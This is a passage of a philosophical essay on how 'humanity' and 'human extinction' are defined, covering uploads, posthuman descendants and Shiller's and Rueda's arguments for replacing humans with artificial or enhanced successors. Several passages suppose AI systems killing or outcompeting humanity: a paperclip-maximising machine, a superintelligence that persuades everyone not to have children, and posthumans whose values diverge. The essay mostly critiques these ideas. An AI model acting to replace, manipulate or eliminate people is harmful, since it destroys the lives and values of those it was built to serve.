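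Her own examples suggest how Frick can avoid it. Someone who wants the Great Sphinx of Giza to last doesn't have to want more sphinxes. A forest does need new trees, because its trees die. If it has 10,000 trees and each lives for 100 years, its owner must plant about 100 trees a year to keep it at that size, but doesn't need a second forest or a larger one. Frick can likewise say that humanity is the thing with final value and that new people are needed only to sustain it.

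### Whether misery ends humanity or spoils it

Finneron-Burns finds it unclear whether Frick thinks humanity would end if people stopped flourishing, or would continue but lose its value. Frick's wording favours the second reading, because he contrasts a flourishing humanity with one that "grimly soldiers on", and humanity could not soldier on if it had already ended. Finneron-Burns argues that on either reading Frick should accept that extinction would not be bad if every life were wretched.

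Her definition makes flourishing part of what humanity is, so universal misery would end humanity. Suppose a tyrant makes everyone wretched for fifty years, and then people overthrow him and live well again. By her definition, humanity went extinct under the tyrant and came back after the revolution. We would more naturally say that humanity had a terrible half-century. If only permanent misery ends humanity, then whether humanity exists under the tyrant depends on whether a revolution succeeds decades later, and the people planning it couldn't know whether humanity still existed.

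The definition also needs a standard of flourishing. If the standard requires good health, enough food and some freedom for nearly everyone, it is doubtful that humanity existed in 1348, when plague was killing a large part of Europe's population. A standard low enough to include that year would count humanity as surviving even amid great misery.

The standard's implications also depend on whether it applies to each person or to people as a group. If it applies to each person, it would exclude someone with severe depression from humanity, which Finneron-Burns surely doesn't intend. A group standard needs a rule for mixed cases. Suppose six billion people are flourishing and two billion are not. Humanity presumably exists and includes all eight billion. If the six billion then became miserable too, nobody would have died or lost any ability, so it would be strange if humanity had disappeared.

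Finneron-Burns's definition also causes a problem for her discussion of sacrifice. She observes that the good of humanity can conflict with the good of individuals. For example, people might have to give up so much to avoid extinction from climate change that they would suffer. She isn't sure whether humanity's value could justify this. On her definition, however, a severe enough sacrifice would end the humanity it was meant to save. The conflict she describes makes more sense if humanity can survive unhappily.

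For these reasons it seems better to say that misery spoils humanity. Her view loses nothing important, since she can still hold that only a flourishing humanity is worth preserving. We can then say that people in a wretched world belong to humanity and deserve better, and that this is why others should help them.

### Why bodies might matter

The uploads Finneron-Burns describes don't catch diseases or feel physical pain, though they can probably still be sad, and they may need to work much less than we do. They still make discoveries, enjoy culture and care about one another. Anyone who opposes extinction because it would prevent people from having good lives has to explain what would be wrong with this future. She admits that those who insist on human bodies must explain this too, since almost everything they value about humans seems to continue.

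Her explanation draws on Williams's view that things can matter to us without mattering to the universe. We feel kinship with our own kind, and it matters to us that humans do the thinking and the singing.

Kinship gives some reason to distinguish humans from machines built from scratch, but it doesn't clearly exclude uploads. If a man's sister became an upload and still remembered their childhood and worried about their mother, he would probably feel closer to her than to a stranger with a human body. Kinship can also extend from one species to the next, because parents would love their children in each of the 20,000 generations it took for a new species to evolve. So the feeling Finneron-Burns appeals to supports a wider definition than hers.

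Bodies could also matter for a more specific reason than kinship, since some of what people value involves having one. An upload can remember dancing, and may be able to dance in a simulation, but it can't give birth or grow old. This explains why a world of uploads would lack some of what we value, but not why uploads couldn't be part of humanity, since childless people are part of humanity even though they never give birth.

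Finneron-Burns's definition of human extinction doesn't support her conclusion that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for human extinction to occur. Suppose the human species dies out in two futures. In one, a billion uploads go on living happily, and in the other, nothing is alive. On her definition, humanity is extinct in both, but someone could accept that and still prefer the future with the uploads.

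### Torres's types of extinction

Torres deals with the same uncertainty by distinguishing at least six types of extinction. In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* disappears forever, and in final extinction it does so without leaving successors. In normative extinction, we have successors, but they lack something that one thinks they ought to have.

One example is a machine that kills everyone in order to make as many paperclips as possible. This extinction is terminal but not final. Most people would say that a successor that only makes paperclips lacks almost everything that matters, so for them the extinction is also normative. Another is a population of machines that behave exactly as we do, holding concerts and running experiments, but are not conscious. Anyone who thinks there can be no value without consciousness will consider this no better than final extinction.

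Bostrom's definition of humanity, taken literally, might include both the paperclip maker and the unconscious musicians, since it mentions only intelligence and origin. The capacities definition might exclude both, because Frick's list includes appreciating art and music. The paperclip maker has no interest in either, and appreciating them seems to require conscious experience, which the musicians lack.

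In a comment on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres describes a further type, phyletic extinction, as *Homo sapiens* becoming a new posthuman species. Torres uses "terminal extinction" there only for cases where we leave no successors, which is "final extinction" in the later definitions.

In *La dictadura del futuro*, Mantella (2026) discusses Torres's distinctions and uses the terms phyletic and normative extinction more broadly than Torres does. Phyletic extinction is the end of a species, and normative extinction is the end of one or more properties that we consider important. Either can happen without the other. If people turned their minds into software, the species would end while thought and feeling continued. In the film *Planet of the Apes*, *Homo sapiens* survives but has lost what makes us call people human. Mantella suggests that climate change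 could similarly leave people with recognisably human skeletons but lives we would hardly recognise as human.

The virus would not cause normative extinction under Torres's definition, because nobody would have succeeded us, but it would under Mantella's for anyone who thinks reason is important. Mantella's definition is more useful here because it lets us describe the virus, the misery and the uploads without first agreeing on what humanity is. We can say that *Homo sapiens* survives the virus but something of great value is lost. People with different values will disagree about which losses count as normative extinction, but they can see what they are disagreeing about.

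Mantella suspects that most people in the Western world would happily stop belonging to *Homo sapiens* if they kept their ability to feel, think, speak and judge, especially if they also gained longer or better lives. He may be right about people who expect to go through the change themselves. But a woman who hopes to wake up as an upload and talk to her friends might feel very differently about dying and leaving the world to machines with the same abilities, which Mantella considers more realistic.

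FUTURES Podcast's *Human Extinction w/ Dr. Émile P. Torres & Prof. Steve Fuller* (2023) also lists premature extinction. The term seems to mean dying out before doing something that ought to have come first, such as completing a theory of the universe. If ordinary humans could never complete one, however long they had, their extinction without successors would be premature in this sense even a billion years from now.

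### How the definition affects the necessity claim

Suppose people want humanity to understand the universe, but only greatly enhanced minds of another species, and no member of *Homo sapiens*, could ever hold the complete theory. On Bostrom's definition, these minds would belong to humanity. Humanity could then understand the universe only if they existed, so the necessity claim would be true and informative. On the species definition, humanity could not understand the universe even if they existed, because they would not belong to it. The necessity claim would still be true, but uninformative.

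With a different value, the claim can be true on one definition and false on another. Suppose people want humanity to last for ten million years, but natural selection would turn *Homo sapiens* into another species, about as clever as we are, within one million. Suppose also that only superhuman guardians could prevent this, by continually correcting our genes, a task too difficult for human minds. On Ord's definition, the new species would be part of humanity as long as its members were moral agents, so no guardians would be needed and the necessity claim would be false. On the species definition, humanity could last ten million years only if the guardians existed throughout, so the claim would be true. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that a narrow definition of humanity can make superhuman beings necessary when a broader one would not.

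The definition can also affect whose values count as human values. Imagine that ordinary people can fully realise everything they value, or would value on reflection. Their enhanced descendants live alongside them and love a kind of music that nobody with ordinary hearing and tastes would care for. On the species definition, love of this music is not a human value, so the full realisation of human values does not require superhuman beings. On Bostrom's definition, the descendants belong to humanity, so their love of the music is a human value, and only superhuman beings can realise it. The necessity claim would then be true, but only because those beings already existed, so it would have given nobody a reason to create them. To persuade people alive now, a defender of the claim has to start from what those people value.

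Such an argument also has to use "humanity" in the same sense throughout. A woman who hopes that humanity will one day understand the universe may be thinking of people like her grandchildren. If we switch to Bostrom's definition at the last step, we have to conclude that a machine that killed her grandchildren and then came to understand the universe would have fulfilled her hope, though she would disagree.

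## Whether successors must descend from us or share our values

A machine that killed a woman's grandchildren and then came to understand the universe would not give her what she hoped for, but the reason is less obvious. The machine might not be related to her in the right way, or it might not care about what she cares about. Superhuman beings could stand in four relations to the people alive now. They could be the same people after enhancement, distant descendants who changed a little in each generation, replacements that people create on purpose, or beings such as aliens who arose without us.

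### The same people, enhanced

Some wishes can come true only if the person who has them survives. A woman who wants to be healthy at 300, or to understand the universe herself, needs to become superhuman and still be the same person.

In Bostrom's example, an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs might think, by his own standards, that the composer Joseph Haydn had the better life. But if someone turned Bloggs into a copy of Haydn, Bloggs would lose his memories, goals and whole personality, and arguably he would no longer exist. Enhancement need not be like this, because a person can gain capacities and keep what she already has. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom suggests that a person can survive larger gains in capacity than losses, such as those caused by brain damage.

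Extending healthy life is the easiest case for preserving identity. If a treatment stopped your ageing while you slept, you might fear that it would go wrong, but you would hardly fear that you wouldn't wake up if it worked. Bostrom compares this to a prisoner with one day to live who is pardoned and can expect another 40 years. The pardon increases his life expectancy more than 14,000 times, but he remains the same person.

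Walter Glannon argues that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable, because memories and plans could not connect its distant parts as the life of one person. Bostrom replies that people can form plans that take centuries, that the old often remember their early adulthood well, and that better memory would remove the problem. Glannon's argument would also imply that it is undesirable for a small child to grow up, since adults don't remember being small children and small children don't plan decades ahead.

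It is less clear that someone could survive a radical change in intelligence or emotion. Bostrom thinks the case for her survival is strongest under seven conditions:

- (a) The changes add new capacities or strengthen old ones, and she loses none that she had.
- (b) They happen gradually, over a long period.
- (c) She chooses each step freely and competently.
- (d) The new capacities don't stop her from using the old ones from time to time.
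- (e) She keeps her old memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions.
- (f) She keeps many of her old relationships and social connections.
- (g) The change fits her life story and her idea of who she is.

A person might survive even if some of these conditions failed. Condition (c), for example, can hardly be necessary for being the same person, since a man forced into exile is still the same man when he arrives. The condition concerns whether he can regard the change as part of his own story. Bostrom also says that we should not judge enhancement more strictly than migration or religious conversion.

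He also turns his comparison with growing up into a dilemma. If the standard for remaining the same person is loose enough for an adult to be the infant she once was, it is probably loose enough for a posthuman to be the adult. If the standard is so strict that the infant doesn't survive, then failing to meet it is no misfortune, because nobody thinks growing up is bad. The second half of the dilemma is less convincing, because an adult may have a marriage or an unfinished book to lose, whereas an infant has no such commitments or plans.

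For human values, condition (e) matters most. Suppose a physicist longs to understand the universe and finally does after two centuries of enhancement, but by then she finds it dull. She has survived, and her wish to understand the universe has come true. But if she wanted to delight in it as well, she has got only half of what she wanted. So even when the superhuman being is the person who had the wish, it matters whether her values survive too.

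### Descendants who change step by step

Many small changes could also produce superhuman beings without anyone living through all of them. Descent alone does little to guarantee that these beings would share our values. H. G. Wells's Eloi, for example, descend from us but have no interest in science.

Mogensen suggests that people who care mainly about the values that will govern the future could count later beings as human if each transition leading to them was ratifiable, meaning that it could be approved. They would pay special attention to changes in values. By this test, descendants with gills and electronic brains could count as human, but descendants who looked exactly like us might not if a tyrant had drugged their ancestors into caring only about obedience.

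Much depends on which generation ratifies the change. Later generations will ratify almost any change that also alters what they approve of, and the tyrant's subjects may be perfectly content. Earlier generations will veto much moral progress if they judge it by whatever opinions they happen to hold. Most slave owners in ancient Athens, for example, would have rejected the abolition of slavery.

A better test is whether the earlier people would accept the change if they understood the reasons for it and thought about them clearly. This fits the idea that human values include what people would value on full reflection. If an Athenian would have turned against slavery after enough reflection, abolition realised his values, even if he defended slavery at the time.

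Even so, each generation's approval of the next doesn't guarantee that the first would approve of the last. Parents and children could agree about nearly everything in every generation, yet the first and last generations could find each other's aims baffling, because small losses compound as they do over 100 small steps of enhancement. If each generation keeps 99 percent of the previous generation's values, about 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰) remain after 100 generations, or roughly 2,500 years, and almost none remain after 1,000 generations. For 90 percent to last through 100 generations, each would have to keep about 99.9 percent.

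We could also require that the first generation would directly endorse the last generation's values. But if superhuman descendants had changed their values for reasons no human brain could follow, the first generation could not check those reasons, however long it reflected.

The figure of 37 percent assumes that every value is equally likely to disappear. Suppose instead that 50 of a society's 100 values never change and the other 50 disappear at a rate of 2 percent per generation. The first generation's children still keep 99 percent of the values, but after 100 generations about 57 of the original 100 remain. Some values, such as admiration for duelling, clearly do disappear, but others, such as love of one's children, may be stable.

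We also can't judge whether the change was a loss from the number of values that survive. Suppose 40 of the 100 values are sound and 60 are mistaken. If values disappear at random at a rate of 1 percent per generation, about 15 sound values and 22 mistaken ones remain after 100 generations. If people instead drop values because they discover flaws in them, they might discard all 60 mistaken values and only three sound ones. Either way 37 remain, but in the second case all of them are sound.

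In practice nobody has such a list, so we have to look at why people changed their minds. People who stop enjoying bullfights because they find out what bulls feel have probably learned something, but people who stop caring about music because a gene for tone-deafness spreads have learned nothing about music. Enhancement creates harder cases. Descendants with far better hearing might find Bach crude, and it would be hard to say whether they had discovered a fault in his music or lost the ability to enjoy it.

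Mogensen observes that our values are no doubt badly mistaken in various ways, so the aim can't be to preserve them all. But starting from them may still offer the best chance of a good future. The alternatives are to leave the future to the indifference of nature or to the values of whichever species gains control next, and he finds neither reassuring.

### Shiller's case for replacement

People could also create their successors deliberately and then make way for them, and Shiller (2017) argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that we should. His argument has roughly these steps.

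1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way we choose.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human shortcomings, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could fulfil.
3. Artificial creatures could therefore have significantly better lives than humans, and use fewer resources.
4. Resources are finite, so whatever goes to humans is unavailable to artificial creatures.
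5. If we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
6. Humans could die out at comparatively low cost to themselves.

Therefore, once such creatures are possible, we should bring about our own extinction and leave our resources to them.

In Shiller's proposal, each human generation would be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He rules out force and suicide, and he doesn't want to bar anyone from having children. He leaves open whether replacing humanity is a duty, claiming only that it would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

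Premise 5 is the argument's main moral claim. Shiller defends it from a more widely accepted principle, that we should not enrich ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. If we go on burning coal, different couples will meet and have different children than under a cleaner policy, so the people who suffer from climate change in 200 years would otherwise never have existed. If their lives are worth living, burning coal did not make them worse off. Anyone who still thinks burning it is wrong must be objecting to a lower level of well-being, whoever has it. Shiller sees no good reason why we should be obliged to avoid lower levels of well-being but not to pursue higher ones.

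He also points out that nearly every policy will both help and harm people in the far future. If only the harms counted, we could hardly do anything. But this shows only that benefits must count for something. Suppose harms count double, and a policy brings benefits of 10 and harms of 3. The policy still comes out ahead, by 10 − 6 = 4. So we can approve of mixed policies while caring more about not making the future worse than about making it better. Even then, a large enough benefit could justify a small sacrifice, and the remaining dispute would be about premise 6 and how small the sacrifice would be.

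People who want humanity to continue would lose something important to them if it ended, even if they lived out their own lives in comfort. Shiller acknowledges this attachment but compares it to bias towards one's own sex or race. Williams would reject the comparison, and his critics Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu allow some loyalty to humanity. People can count the end of their families and traditions as a loss without proving that humans have greater cosmic importance.

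Shiller answers three objections of his own:

- **Human imperfections may make life richer.** He replies that we could then give artificial creatures whichever imperfections improve a life, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right ones by luck.
- **We could improve humans instead.** He thinks it would probably be easier to start afresh than to repair bodies that evolution did not design for repair. Human bodies would also still need a great deal of food and space.
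- **Humans add to the diversity of the world.** He replies that artificial creatures could be far more varied, and that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

The last reply is a larger concession than it seems. Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources. A human needs 10 and has a life worth 60, while an artificial creature needs 2 and has a life worth 90. Using all the resources for artificial creatures would produce a total well-being of 45,000, compared with 6,000 for humans. If we reserve a tenth of the resources for ten humans, the total is 41,100, less than 9 percent below the maximum. With numbers like these, the argument mostly supports creating artificial creatures and gives little reason for the last humans to disappear.

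Shiller invites sceptics to treat the argument as a reason to doubt one of its assumptions. They could deny that artificial minds are possible or that we could know we had made one, or they could argue that something about humans is irreplaceable or that we owe future generations little. Doubt about whether we could recognise an artificial mind seems particularly serious. If the new creatures turned out not to be conscious, nobody would be left to notice that we had given up billions of worthwhile lives for nothing.

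The argument also concerns how well lives go, so it doesn't require superhuman ability. A population of kind, permanently healthy machines no cleverer than us could satisfy it. They might realise some human values by writing good novels and enjoying mathematics, but they would be no nearer than we are to a theory beyond human understanding. Shiller even finds it about as plausible that we should replace all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much. Doing so would realise few of the values of people who love whales and forests.

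### Rueda on the interests of posthumanity

A similar argument supports replacing ourselves through genetic change. In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, Rueda (2022) formulates and rejects the principle that humans have a duty to direct enhancement towards a posthuman existence substantially more valuable than ours.

The principle extends Julian Savulescu's idea that parents who are going to have a child should choose, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. Most people want humanity to have descendants. If humanity is like a parent and posthumans would have the best lives, humanity should apparently choose posthuman descendants. Someone completely impartial between species might conclude that we should accept our own extinction to bring this about. Rueda argues that three problems outweigh whatever appeal this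 has.

Many people would refuse to take part in the transition, so humans and posthumans would probably coexist, perhaps with severe inequality or violence between them. A defender of the principle could reply that a world with both might still be better than one without posthumans. Rueda says coexistence would not satisfy the principle, because its ultimate goal is to replace humans completely. But the principle as he words it requires only that a more valuable form of existence come about, and humans could survive alongside it.

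The plan may also be unjust to the generations who pay for it. Money spent on enhancing the whole population can't go towards poverty or climate change, and laboratory animals would suffer in the research. Posthumans might never arrive, for instance if an asteroid struck halfway through. The fairness objection is a good one, but uncertainty about success won't by itself persuade everyone to reject the plan. Suppose the human future is worth 100, the programme would subtract 10, and success would add 100. Someone who only maximises expected value will support the programme if its chance of success is above 10 percent, regardless of who bears the burden.

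Rueda's remaining objection, the alignment problem, is that posthumans may not value what we value. He quotes Anders Sandberg's remark that "posthumans may mostly value things we are unable to care about". If so, we could make great sacrifices to give them lives that they would not consider especially good. One could reply that we already improve the lives of animals very different from us, but we can study those animals to see what they prefer, and nobody can study posthumans yet.

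Bostrom argues that we can defend posthuman capacities by appealing to things we already value, such as health and intelligence. Rueda finds this unconvincing, because Bostrom also thinks we can no more imagine posthuman life than chimpanzees can imagine ours. But these claims are compatible, because we can have good reasons to develop a capacity without knowing what we will value once we have it. For example, a parent can have good reasons to teach a child to read without knowing which books she will love.

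The alignment problem weakens the necessity claim more than it weakens Bostrom's view that becoming posthuman could be good. Bostrom's view may require only that posthumans use their abilities in some worthwhile way, but to realise human values, superhuman beings must use their abilities for what humans value. If they could complete physics but spent their time on something else, physics would remain incomplete.

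Rueda adds that posthumans might also become dissatisfied and seek their own extinction to make way for still better successors. The argument from better lives gives them no reason not to. If every species gave way as soon as a happier one became possible, none might last long enough to finish anything, but the necessity claim requires superhuman beings who last.

### Killing, persuading and living side by side

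Bostrom opposes replacing the people who are alive now. He imagines someone instantly and painlessly killing all six billion people then living and replacing them with six billion very similar people. Music, science and friendship would continue as before, but he says we should strongly resist this replacement because six billion people would die against their will. "Human beings are not disposable," he writes. For similar reasons, he wants as many existing people as possible to have the chance to become posthuman, instead of having posthumans added to the population or replace it.

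In this case, the replacements have the right abilities and values, but replacing us with them would still be terrible. People value their own lives and those of particular other people, and no substitute can realise those values, however similar or superior.

The case in which people are killed and replaced by similar people isn't a counterexample to Shiller, since he doesn't want anyone to die early. Without the killing, everyone would live out a normal life before similar people took over, as already happens in every century. Bostrom also says that we may prefer future people to be posthuman if their lives would be more worthwhile than those of the humans who would otherwise exist. He and Shiller therefore agree more than one might expect about who should come next, and disagree mainly about what to offer people who are already alive.

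Torres distinguishes how bad dying out is from how bad its aftermath is, and compares how three groups of philosophers would judge extinction caused by a superintelligence. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only insofar as dying out involves suffering or cuts lives short. On further-loss views, it is also bad because of what will be missing afterwards. Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without us, although most of them oppose using violence to bring about extinction.

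Suppose the machine uses sound philosophical arguments to persuade everyone not to have children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. Equivalence theorists would find nothing bad in this, and most pro-extinctionists would welcome it. Further-loss theorists would consider it a great loss if the machine lacked what they think a worthy successor should have. If they considered the machine worthy, many of them would not call the outcome human extinction. If such a machine had instead killed everyone, they could condemn it for mass murder and still say that humanity continued.

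These verdicts all assume that humans disappear, but Ćirković (2026) argues that they need not in *The penalty of Adams*, a polemical review of books by Adam Kirsch and Adam Becker. Kirsch groups transhumanists with radical environmentalists who would welcome our extinction, because he thinks both look forward to a world without us. Ćirković calls this a false symmetry, because new forms of life don't have to eliminate old ones. Bacteria did not die out when cells with nuclei evolved, and birds flourished alongside mammals. He says that most transhumanists think the extinction of ordinary humans is neither necessary nor desirable.

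His examples show that coexistence is possible, but they are weak evidence of how likely it is. Bacteria and birds are large groups, and a group can prosper while many of its species die out. The Neanderthals, who were much closer to us than bacteria are to mammals, died out within several thousand years of our ancestors' arrival in Europe. Superhuman beings who wanted the same land and energy as humans might be more like our ancestors than like the first mammals.

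Ćirković also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says that future AIs will be our descendants, and that fighting them because they seem strange would be a huge evolutionary mistake. Natural selection favours caring for descendants because they carry copies of one's genes, and AIs would carry none. Even if Hanson were right about evolution, it wouldn't follow that we should care about AIs. Adopting an unrelated child isn't a mistake, and parents have no duty to give power to a cruel child just because he is their descendant.

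Ćirković says that human values could survive even if ordinary humans disappeared. He describes a posthuman form that would keep all human values, knowledge and creativity and add more. Such successors could fulfil many human hopes. Critics who fear such a future mostly doubt that anyone could pass on human values so completely.

### Aliens and the fragility of value

Beings who arose independently of us could fulfil the wish that someone should understand the universe. An alien civilisation may have completed physics a billion years ago. If so, the wish has already come true, and physicists on Earth need not do any more work for its sake. Few physicists would be satisfied with this, which supports Handfield's requirement of some cultural continuity with our own work. Aliens could meet that requirement if they learned of our questions and carried on from where we stopped.

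Whether unrelated beings could realise human values more widely depends on how closely their values would have to match ours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence, argues that value is fragile. In his view, human values have many components, and a future shaped by minds that lacked even one important component could lose nearly all its worth. Even minds that were not hostile and shared most of our values could produce a future we would find empty.

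Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. He describes minds that want exciting experiences but don't mind repetition. They would search for the most exciting experience possible, then repeat it across whole galaxies for as long as the stars lasted. Each moment would feel new to them. In another of his examples, minds don't care about conscious experience, so they fill the universe with machines that make real discoveries without enjoying them.

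The thesis is stronger than the claim that human values are complicated. If a future's value came from ten independent components of equal worth, losing one would remove only 10 percent of that value. But Yudkowsky's examples are components that affect everything else. Without consciousness, for example, nobody enjoys the music or feels the friendship. The thesis is therefore very plausible for some components and much less so for others. A civilisation without humour would lack something most of us love, but its people could still care for one another and understand the stars.

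Some critics reply that boredom would arise in almost any intelligent being, because a mind that never tries anything new will miss better ways of reaching its goals. This explains why a mind would explore, but not why it would go on exploring after it had found the best option. A prospector who only wants gold will stop looking once he is sure he has found the richest mine, while a traveller who loves new places will keep travelling.

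A more promising reply is that we may not need to copy human values one by one. If creatures who evolve in groups and depend on one another tend to develop curiosity and affection, we could try to preserve the conditions that produce these traits and let successors develop them in their own way. But evolution has also produced cruelty and tribal loyalty, and a mind that engineers design from scratch need not have evolved in a group.

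Another objection is that human societies have lost and gained many values over the last 100 generations without life becoming worthless. Suppose human values had 100 components, losing any one would ruin the future, and each had a 1 percent chance of disappearing in a given generation. The chance of losing none in a single generation would be only 37 percent. So either few components are that important, or the important ones rarely disappear.

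Both seem to be true, but a defender of fragility can explain why the important components last. Every generation so far has had much the same kind of brain, so every generation has been conscious and has tired of repetition, whatever else it believed. Superhuman beings are the most likely to have different brains, or none. If only three components were essential and each had a 1 percent chance of disappearing per generation, the chance of all three surviving 100 generations would be about 5 percent.

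The claim that human values are fragile is also compatible with letting them change. Yudkowsky wants future beings to inherit both human morals and the standards people use to criticise and revise them. The descendants of ancient Athenians could therefore give up slavery and still keep what Yudkowsky thinks is worth preserving.

It also does not imply that only our descendants could have a worthwhile future. Yudkowsky names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as perhaps the three most important human qualities, and suggests that if an alien species had evolved only these, we might even want to be its friends. Such aliens could share many of our hopes despite having no ancestors in common with us, and a machine we had built might have none of those hopes.
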